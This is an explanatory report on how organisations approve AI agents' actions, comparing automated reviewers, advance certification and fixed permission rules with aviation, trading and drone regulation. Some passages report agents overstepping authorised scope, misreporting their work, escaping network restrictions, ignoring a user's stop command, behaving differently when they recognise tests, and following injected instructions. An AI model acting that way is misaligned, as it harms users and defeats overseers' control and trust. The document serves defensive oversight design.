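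Auto mode could still be vulnerable, even though no attack succeeded in the 720 runs. Those runs covered 72 scenarios ten times each, and repeated runs of one scenario are not independent tests. A clean result on 72 scenarios is compatible with an attack success rate of around 4% on new ones. Gridinsoft's *Claude Code Auto Mode* discusses a five-run laboratory demonstration, published later in August, in which an attack on auto mode worked.

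The third comparison used real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. For each session, a model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

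Users chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have had different skills or given the agent safer work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally dangerous. A fair test would randomly assign sessions to modes and count harm in every session.

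### Codex's auto-review

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. It requests approval to do anything outside the sandbox, and in auto-review mode the request goes to a second Codex agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them within the sandbox and sent 720 to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three it stopped to ask the user, whom manual approval would have interrupted 720 times.

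The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When destructive deletions and data tampering are included, it refused 90.2% of injections. OpenAI says that most of those misses were not serious, and that its researchers often agreed with the reviewer. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks requests that users would approve, but it is weaker evidence of safety, because tired users approve bad requests too.

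The two companies made opposite choices about context. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look things up. It can therefore check where a value came from, but it is exposed to hostile text that auto mode's classifier never receives. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can override a refusal for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer may still refuse it.

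### What users can control

These products suit people who would otherwise face constant prompts, but users may not know when a model is deciding for them. In May and June, Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI alongside their survey of 21 proposed systems. The commercial agents mostly left users to choose between frequent prompts and automated review that they could not inspect or control in detail. In the Claude chatbot, a tool set to "Needs approval" created an email draft without asking. Users could prevent such automatic approvals only by blocking the tool. Codex had a visible switch for auto-review, but it covered every tool in the session. The researchers could not examine the closed software, and both companies have changed their products since.

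The 21 proposals did better on some of these points. Twelve enforced permissions deterministically, so the same action under the same policy always got the same answer. Twelve reduced the work of setting permissions, and eleven gave policies a precise formal basis, but none did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which most of the commercial agents allowed.

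Claude Code's auto mode was not among the five agents, and its users can turn it off. In October Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps, so a model will approve actions for many more people.

### How far to trust a reviewing model

Gekker and colleagues expect similar models to share blind spots, which is a serious worry when one model reviews another. Trębacz and colleagues argue for a separate reviewer because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval boundary as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to judge the action. Auto mode also withholds the agent's arguments from the reviewer. Both measures help against persuasion and conflicting goals, but neither gives the reviewer knowledge that both models lack. By default, the agent and the reviewer in auto mode are both Claude models, and if the usual reviewer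 is unavailable, the model running the session can do the review. Neither company reports how often agent and reviewer fail together. One way to find out would be to compare how often a reviewer misses mistakes by its own model family with how often it misses equally serious mistakes by others.

Using a different model as the reviewer would not supply context that both models lack. Anthropic warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions when it knew too little about the user's environment. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clean-up command that removes temporary files in one project and source code in another. The command's effect depends on instructions stored in the project, so a reviewer that reads only the command cannot tell which files it will remove.

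Their system, Caper, first runs the command in a sandbox with no network access and records which files it changes and which connections it attempts. A reviewing model then compares these effects with the user's task. If the model approves, the changes stand; otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state. On 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, the harm rate was 6.7% with Caper and 14.8% to 21.2% with six other systems, including auto mode. The researchers also built 102 tasks in which the damage came from a tool that the command called. Caper's harm rate on these was 7.8%, against at least 35.3% for the others, and it blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. The researchers designed this second test around the problem that Caper addresses. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the results don't measure Anthropic's product as sold.

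Trial runs work better for files than for payments, because no system can roll back a transfer once the money has gone. The invoice agent could still try each payment on a copy of the company's accounts, which would show, for example, whether someone had already paid the invoice.

Even with full context, a reviewing model offers no guarantee. OpenAI's own testers found cases in which auto-review could be misled, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems ever to provide deterministic guarantees. They add that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look benign, or do harm inside the sandbox, where auto-review doesn't check. Deny rules, which apply before the model's review, can make some refusals certain. For other requests, the value of automated review depends on what it replaces. Anthropic calls it a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch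 off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully.

Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes production changes, but this is worth the money only if the reviewer catches errors the model misses. Take again a $10,000 payment to a new account, with a 1% chance of being wrong. If the model catches 89% of errors, the expected loss is $11. Ten minutes of a clerk's time costs $5, so the clerk must catch at least 45% of the remaining errors to justify the expense. The testers caught only about 5% of what auto mode missed, and a clerk who reads the same request as the model could easily do as badly.

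## Approving the agent before it is let in

A clerk or a reviewing model starts work after the agent already has its tools and its credential. An organisation can also decide beforehand whether the agent should have them at all. This kind of advance approval judges the actor, not the act. Before a finance department connects an invoice agent to the bank, for example, someone has to settle:

- the design, meaning the model, instructions and tools that make up the agent
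- the use, such as paying registered suppliers but not running the payroll
- the evidence, such as results on old invoices with some forged ones mixed in
- the approver, who must be free to say no and preferably doesn't need the launch to happen on time
- the conditions, such as a payment limit
- the changes that reopen the approval, such as a new model or an extra tool

Without the last item, the company may end up relying on a decision about an agent it no longer runs.

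Approving an agent in advance costs little per action. If testing costs $50,000 and the agent makes 500,000 payments in a year, the approval costs 10 cents a payment, compared with 25 cents for a clerk who spends 30 seconds on each. Advance approval also adds no delay once the agent is running, but the approver has to judge actions that nobody has seen yet.

### How regulators certify an aircraft

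Aviation has perhaps the most developed system of advance approval. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new airliner roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer applies, and the two sides settle which safety rules the design must meet.
2. They agree how the manufacturer will show compliance with each rule, for example by calculation, simulator trial or flight test.
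3. The manufacturer does the work. FAA engineers, or people acting for the FAA, check the results and record whether the design complies.
4. The FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design within stated operating limits.
5. If the manufacturer later changes the design, it applies for an amended certificate.

A type certificate covers only an aircraft's design. According to the View from the Wing blog post *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a production certificate confirms that the factory can build the design repeatedly, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that a particular finished aircraft matches that design and is safe to fly.

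Test flights alone could never provide the evidence needed to approve an aircraft. Under the rules, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by flying would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying nonstop. Manufacturers therefore analyse the design in a system safety assessment, where engineers work out what would happen if each part failed, how likely that is, and whether a backup or the crew would cope. The assessment is reliable only if its assumptions about what the system can do and how pilots will respond are correct.

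US law lets the FAA delegate some of the checking to qualified people outside the government. Boeing has a unit of employees who act for the FAA when they check compliance. The manufacturer has far more engineers than the regulator and knows its own design better. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form.

### How MCAS outgrew its assessment

In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX as a new version of an airliner it had first approved in 1967. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered a function called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail.

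MCAS began as a modest addition for tight turns at high speed, and it acted only if the aircraft was both at a steep angle to the airflow and pulling a high g-force. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where it had to move the tail further, and raised the limit for one activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The g-force condition no longer made sense at low speed, so a wrong reading from one angle sensor was enough to activate the system.

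The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes how the approval fell behind changes to the design. Boeing did not consistently update the safety assessment as MCAS changed, and nobody properly re-examined the assumptions behind it. The documents sent to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as one complete function, so a reader would have had to piece together how it worked from scattered files.

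The rule for modified aircraft made the problem worse. It required Boeing to assess only the parts it had changed and the parts those changes affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process. It found that the process worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with their cumulative effect and with how systems and pilots interact, so a design can comply with every applicable rule and still be unsafe.

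Information about MCAS also failed to reach people who needed it. MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual during certification, which left the FAA board that assesses pilot training only partly aware of the function. Boeing assumed in its analysis that pilots would act at once to relieve heavy control forces, but the crews on the two accident flights did not respond as assumed.

In September 2020 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a report by its majority staff. The committee found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume a response within about four seconds. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, and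 the committee found no sign that they had told the agency.

The international panel thought a regulator could let a company check much of its own work without compromising safety, as long as the regulator stayed engaged. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. It had too few specialists on the project, and the panel heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for it. In December 2020 Congress responded with a law requiring manufacturers to disclose systems that move the controls without the pilot's input, and requiring the FAA to approve the people who act on its behalf.

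Boeing has since regained part of the authority it lost. The FAA had stopped it from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks. After eight months in which both had similar quality findings, the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue all of them again from 20 July 2026, with continued inspections and audits. The FAA renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years in May 2025.

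The alternate weeks were a sensible way to compare inspectors, but the inspections tested only production quality. An aircraft with MCAS would have passed if it had been built exactly as the FAA approved it. Similarly, a company could check that every running copy of an agent matches the approved version without learning whether the approval was sound.

### Trading algorithms in the European Union

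A trading firm may change its software many times a year, so an approval process that can take an aircraft maker five years would be too slow for it. Under the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, the firm approves its own software.

Before a firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm, it must test the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading. The tests have to give confidence that the algorithm will behave as intended, won't contribute to disorderly markets, and will keep working when markets are under stress. The firm also tests whether its software works correctly with the exchange's systems. Someone designated by senior management then authorises the deployment.

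The firm must also control the deployment by setting limits in advance on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses. A mistake that the tests missed should then show up while it is still small.

The firm reviews all its algorithmic trading once a year. Risk-management staff write a validation report, internal auditors (if the firm has them) examine it, and senior management approves it. The review includes a stress test at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Between reviews, a responsible person must check any material change to the live system before it is made, and must check bigger changes in more depth.

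This model would be easier to apply to agents than aircraft certification, since it requires approval for each substantial update and lets the firm move at its own pace. Its weakness is that the firm approves its own algorithms, though regulators can ask for the records. The firm also decides whether an update is substantial, even when it is in a hurry.

### Authorisation to operate in US federal agencies

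A US federal agency may not run an information system until a senior official, the authorising official, has signed an authorisation to operate. The official reads a package containing the security plan, an assessor's report and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. By signing, the official accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. The official can attach conditions to the authorisation or refuse it.

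Federal policy long required a new authorisation at least every three years. On that timetable, a running system's latest assessment was on average 18 months old. Meanwhile, staff installed software, opened connections and changed settings, and attackers found new weaknesses in parts that had not changed.

A simple model shows how fast a snapshot goes stale. If important changes arrive at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened t years after the assessment is

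e^(−r × t)

If such changes happen four times a year on average, the chance that the system is still the one the official approved is 37% after three months and 2% after a year. After three years, it is almost certainly a different system.

Ongoing authorisation replaced part of this cycle. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidance on continuous security monitoring in 2011, and in 2013 the White House budget office told agencies to move towards such monitoring. In 2016 the office revised its main policy document, Circular A-130, and dropped the fixed three-year renewal for systems with a good enough monitoring programme. These systems still need a full initial authorisation. Automated tools and assessors then check different controls at different intervals, and the official reviews the risk on a schedule and after events such as a serious new vulnerability or a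 significant change.

Two programmes took this further in 2025, though both kept the initial approval decision. In March, FedRAMP, which assesses cloud services for federal agencies, announced a route called 20x, in which providers replace much of their written documentation with security indicators that software can check repeatedly. FedRAMP began with low-risk services and planned to open the route more widely in 2026. In September, the Pentagon announced a new risk-management scheme to replace static checklists with automated, continuous assessment.

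These authorisations concern a system's security: who can reach it, how it protects data and how quickly staff fix weaknesses. An agent running on a fully authorised cloud service could still use a valid credential to delete the wrong records, so an approval for agents would also have to cover what the agents do.

### What an approval of an agent would cover

An agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, tools and environment. A company therefore learns fairly little about the agent it plans to use from a test of the model alone. For example, the same model could draft payments for a clerk or send them itself.

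The invoice company might sort changes as follows.

| Part | Change that can wait for the next review | Change that voids the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Model | None, unless tests have covered the new version | The vendor replaces the model or retrains it |
| Instructions | Finance corrects a supplier's name | Finance tells the agent to settle disputes itself |
| Tools | A read-only search returns results faster | The payment tool accepts a new type of transfer |
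| Environment | The company adds storage | Suppliers gain the right to edit their own account numbers |
| Use | Invoices arrive from another office under the same rules | The agent takes over payroll |

The environment is probably the easiest part to forget. If suppliers gain the ability to edit the register, the agent's reliance on it becomes dangerous, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. Agents that keep notes from earlier tasks pose a similar problem, because the notes act as extra instructions that no approver has read. The company could clear the notes regularly or include the agent's memory in its tests.

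Software can enforce part of this table. At approval, the company records a digital fingerprint of the instructions, tool definitions and settings, and the enforcement point blocks any agent whose fingerprint differs. The company can't fingerprint a model that runs on a vendor's servers, so it has to request a fixed version by name and rely on the vendor not to change the model served under that name.

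The MCAS case also suggests comparing each new version with the last fully tested one, not with its immediate predecessor. If ten updates each raise the rate of overreach by 10%, each increase may look too small to matter, but together they multiply the rate by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰).

Testing everything again after each update may be impractical. US medical-device law offers a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes in advance the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what effects they might have. If the regulator accepts the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make changes that stay within the plan without a new application. The Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance on such plans for devices that use AI in December 2024. An invoice company could do the same, for example by allowing new invoice formats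 if the agent passes a fixed set of tests.

The pace of AI releases makes some such arrangement necessary. OpenAI published a system card, its report on a model's tests and safeguards, for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to the card's change log, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on 22 September for two sibling models and another on 29 September for "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. Three more assessments followed: *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026) on 7 October, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) on 26 October, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) on 17 November. OpenAI therefore issued six assessments in under eleven weeks. A company that used only one of these models would face fewer changes, but a yearly certificate would still fall behind.

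### How many tests are enough

If an agent completes n independent trials without a particular kind of failure, the true rate of that failure could still be as high as about 3/n. At that rate, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or about 5%.

Suppose the invoice agent processes 10,000 old invoices without the runaway fault appearing. The fault could still occur in as many as 3 of every 10,000 payments, which at 2,000 payments a day is more than once every two working days. To show with the same confidence that it occurs less than once in a working year of 500,000 payments, the company would need 1.5 million trials without the fault, or three years of its invoices. Tests can therefore measure common errors well, such as the one wrong payment in 2,000, but they provide little information about rare disasters.

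Aviation fills this gap by analysing the design and, for complex systems, by checking how the developers specified, built and verified them. Nobody can yet analyse a large language model this way. An engineer can prove that the payment software around the model will reject any payment above $5,000, but not that the model will never generate a request for one. This is probably the best reason not to rely on advance approval alone for a high-stakes system.

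### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

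The same model had become better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that gave up less easily but sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Persistence may well explain both changes, so a company that tested only task completion would have preferred the new version.

OpenAI said it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. It had also stopped a training run on 20 September after an agent got round its network restrictions, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that this was a different model. GPT-6.1 Astra's version number suggests a minor update, and earlier in September OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. If OpenAI had relied on that assessment instead of testing GPT-6.1 Astra separately, customers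 would have received a model that was weak at staying within that scope.

An approver can also approve an agent with conditions. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, it planned to let only a group of testers use the model for advanced cyber-security work at first, while other customers got its remaining capabilities.

In each of these decisions, OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether it was met. It had a commercial reason to approve GPT-6.1 and still refused, which counts in its favour. But the press accounts of the refusal give no threshold or failure rates. Nearly two months later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before widening the model's internal use, the company evaluated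 the model's behaviour, tightened the isolation of its research environments and built a central system that can stop the model's tasks.

Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave obstacles it met out of reports on its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons for refusing GPT-6.1. The fault may be much milder in GPT-6.2, but without a published threshold an outsider can't tell why GPT-6.2 passed and GPT-6.1 failed.

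### Proposals for a licence

A licence would move the decision from the developer to a public authority. In September 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that build high-risk or sophisticated general-purpose models. Two years later they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

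Both proposals deal with developers and their models, so neither would help a bank determine whether it had given its invoice agent too broad a token. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) favors relying on the agencies that already regulate each industry, at least in the near term, because they have legal powers now and know the systems in which AI will work. It accepts that some general-purpose chatbots may fall under no existing agency, and that a government can combine the two approaches. For agents, an industry regulator seems the better fit because it can examine the model together with its tools and its use, although the FAA, an experienced industry regulator, lost track of MCAS.

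An agent may behave differently in use than in testing, which is a serious objection to any approval based on tests. Suppose an agent oversteps in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, which it does 80% of the time. Its measured rate would be 0.4%, and it would pass a limit of 0.5%. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, and expects test results to become more misleading over time. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, but a good result becomes harder to interpret. Making tests resemble real work is a partial answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simulation of deployment based on the company's internal Codex traffic, alongside outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

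Regulators would also have no agreed standard to apply. In 2024 Corrigan and colleagues identified a lack of test standards and a shortage of expert staff as obstacles across the federal government, and recent results suggest that standards are still a problem. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within scope, yet the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks on software supply chains, as Mint reports. Both findings can be true, because the tests put the models in different situations, but a licensing authority would have to decide which one to rely on. The measurements also change. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected some of its health scores because of a misconfigured evaluation, and updated some of its alignment tests.

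Licensing may also protect the companies that already dominate. A $2 million assessment costs $20 per customer for a developer with 100,000 customers and $20,000 for one with 100, and frequent updates multiply the bill. Large developers can also influence the tests more easily. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, critics suspected that he wanted to keep competitors out. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses licensing sympathetically but also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. A government could reduce small developers' disadvantage by paying for shared test facilities and requiring a licence only where an agent can do serious harm. A small firm would then need no licence for an agent that books meetings, but would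 face the same tests as its larger rivals for one that moves money.

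## Rules and limits set in advance

An organisation can decide in advance which of an approved agent's actions will go through, even if it can't predict everything the agent will do. Someone describes a class of actions, such as payments of up to $5,000 to registered suppliers, and decides once whether to allow them, refuse them or send them to a person. Software at the enforcement point then compares every action with the description and applies the decision. The check takes a fraction of a second and gives the same result at any hour.

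A standing rule of this kind differs from an instruction to the model. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and kept going when she told it to stop. If the mail server had refused all deletions without her confirmation, it would have mattered much less whether the model followed her instruction.

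### Drone flights under a ceiling

In the United States, commercial operators of small drones need permission from air traffic control before flying in the controlled airspace around an airport. When this requirement took effect in August 2016, FAA staff processed every request by hand. A backlog of tens of thousands of requests built up and operators waited 104 days on average, according to the FAA's *Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC) Concept of Operations* (2020). The FAA built the LAANC system in response.

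1. Air traffic staff divide the airspace around an airport into a grid and set an altitude ceiling for each cell.
2. A pilot enters the place, altitude, date, start time and duration of a flight in an app from a company that the FAA has approved.
3. The app compares the request with the grid and with other restrictions, such as temporary bans on flying.
4. If the flight stays at or below the ceiling and breaks no other restriction, the pilot gets permission within seconds and the FAA gets a copy.
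5. If the flight would go above the ceiling but no higher than 400 feet, a commercial pilot can ask the air traffic manager, who approves or denies the request.

The FAA illustrates this with a photographer who wants to photograph a property four miles from San Francisco's main airport. The ceiling there is 100 feet, so a two-hour flight at up to 100 feet gets automatic approval. Another operator wants to survey a golf course at the same height, about a mile from the airport at Easton, Maryland. The ceiling there is zero, so a person reviews the request and, in the example, refuses it after five days. The remaining options include a lower flight or a cherry picker.

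A pilot may not fly if nobody answers the request. Under the current order, the FAA's *Low Altitude Authorization Notification Capability*, an unanswered request lapses three hours before the planned start. The FAA's *Part 107 Airspace Authorizations* tells pilots to submit such requests at least 72 hours ahead. Air traffic staff can cancel any permission, including an automatic one. The cancellation takes effect only after the pilot acknowledges it, and staff can phone if time is short.

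LAANC checks a pilot's plan but doesn't control the flight, so a pilot with permission for 100 feet can still climb to 300. An enforcement point for an agent can stop this kind of violation, because a payment goes out only if the tool call passes the check.

Operators have relied on case-by-case FAA exemptions and waivers to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, to make such flights routine. An operator would need a permit for lower-risk flights or a certificate for larger and riskier operations, and could then fly repeatedly within set conditions. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) lists remote identification and the ability to detect and avoid other aircraft among the proposed requirements.

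The FAA's Part 108 drone rule has taken a long time to write. More than half of the first round of comments dealt with right of way between drones and crewed aircraft, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*, and the FAA took further comments on the subject until February 2026. On 3 December 2026 the final rule was still under White House review, where it had been since July. AVweb reported that Congress had set a deadline of 7 December.

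The drafters of a general rule have to settle such a dispute for everyone in advance, while officials who decide case by case can leave it open or settle it differently for different applicants. Drafters also can't foresee every case, so the FAA is keeping a way to make exceptions. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* describes an April 2026 notice on waivers for particular drone operations, such as disaster relief and trials of new technology.

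### The Market Access Rule

LAANC's altitude check doesn't depend on how many other drones have permission for the same cell. A stock market needs limits on totals as well, because a thousand small orders can do as much damage as one large order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that send orders directly to exchanges, whether for customers or for themselves. Their controls must be reasonably designed to:

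- prevent orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance
- prevent erroneous orders, meaning those outside set limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period, and those that look like duplicates

The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Because the rule requires prevention, a report that arrives after the trade does not satisfy it.

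The invoice agent could have the same limits: a maximum amount for each payment, a cap on payments every 15 minutes, and a check for repeated invoice numbers. The company would also need a limit on the combined total its agents pay out.

### What was missing at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large US broker, broke the rule on 1 August 2012 and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure through the firm's software.

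Knight's router took customers' orders, split each into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders with the flag reached that server, they activated Power Peg.

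Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, two years after Knight stopped using the function, engineers moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. The server therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

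Knight had controls in several places, but none could stop the router.

| Place | What Knight had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the router | Checks on incoming orders | These checks could not help, because the 212 orders were genuine |
| At the router's exit | A price limit, which did not cover orders received before the market opened for the opening auction | A comparison of orders going out with orders coming in, and a procedure to halt the router |
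| The account that collected unmatched trades | A position limit of $2 million | A link from that limit to the router |
| The whole firm | A screen on which staff watched positions after each trade | A capital threshold that blocked further orders |

The screen didn't show the limits, so staff had to memorize them. It also gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the growing position at the opening but could not quickly tell where it came from. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the incident, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and this activated Power Peg there too.

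The $2 million limit would probably have been enough if Knight had connected it to the router. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in long and short positions combined. If these built up evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so the limit would have stopped the router within the first second. At the same ratio of loss to position, Knight would have lost about $140,000. The account also held positions from other sources, so a hard limit might sometimes have interrupted normal trading.

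A limit on the total position would have worked without anyone foreseeing the reused flag or the missed server. Knight tended to fix only the fault that had just caused harm. In October 2011 a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system but did not examine whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system. One of its trading groups already automatically shut down some strategies when losses passed a limit, much as Citigroup's New York desk had the hard limit that its London desk lacked.

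Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule, according to the SEC (2013).

### One rule over a tool and its arguments

Agent developers can repeat Knight's mistake by checking a system's inputs but not its outputs. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that, by default, they let developers choose which tools an agent has but do not authorise each call. An agent with a payment tool can pay any amount to anyone unless the developer adds a check or the bank refuses.

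Surapani and colleagues divide least privilege for agents into five levels. For the invoice agent, the company would decide which tools the agent has, whether the current step needs the payment tool, which amounts and accounts that tool accepts, how much supplier data goes back to the model, and how much of this authority passes to another agent that takes over part of the job.

Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, works mainly on tools and their arguments. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids the calls that meet them. Two rules for the invoice agent might read:

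- forbid "pay invoice" when the amount is above $5,000, and ask a clerk
- allow "pay invoice" when the account is on the approved list

Progent applies the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. It allows a $1,000 payment to an approved account but refers an $8,000 payment to the clerk, even if the account is approved. A $900 payment to an unknown account matches no rule, so Progent blocks it and returns an error message, which the agent can use to try something else.

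No model takes part in this check, so injected text can't influence how the rules are applied. But the permissions an agent needs vary from task to task, and someone has to write the rules. Progent uses a language model to draft them from the user's request and revise them as the agent gathers more information. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice.

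1. The first set of rules allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack. The model proposes rules that allow reading mail, looking up the Slack account and posting there. These widen what the agent may do, so they need approval.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model narrows the posting rule to that recipient, and the change takes effect automatically.
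4. One of the messages contains injected text telling the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Sending email would need another widening. Even if the text fools the model into proposing one, it can't take effect without approval.

A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, decides whether a change widens or narrows the rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, a change to P′ goes through automatically only when

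A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so the agent's authority can only stay the same or shrink between approvals.

On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. Progent was set to approve every widening of the agent's permissions, as a careless user might, so the result didn't depend on human vigilance. The first set of rules alone cut the rate to 2.5%. Those runs used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, both to run the agent and to write the rules, and newer models resist injection much better on their own.

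Progent can't stop an attack that stays within what the task needs, such as a web page that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product. It also doesn't check the text that an agent shows its user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that the guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. Having a model draft the rules saves work but can introduce other mistakes. An organisation can therefore set fixed rules that take priority over the drafted ones, so that no rule for a single task can lift the finance department's $5,000 limit.

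### The smallest set of permissions

Many services divide access into scopes, which are named permissions such as "read calendar" or "send mail". *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) arranges these scopes in a hierarchy, so that permission to edit a calendar includes permission to read it, and then finds the smallest set of scopes that covers a task.

In outline, this is an optimisation problem. Each scope s has a cost c, which is higher for more dangerous permissions, and x is 1 if the agent gets the scope and 0 if not. The system minimises

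Σ cₛxₛ

on the condition that at least one chosen scope covers every tool call the task needs. In an invented example, an agent has to read a calendar and send an email. Reading the calendar costs 1, editing it costs 3, sending mail costs 2 and full control of the mailbox costs 5. The cheapest sufficient set is "read calendar" and "send mail", at a total cost of 3.

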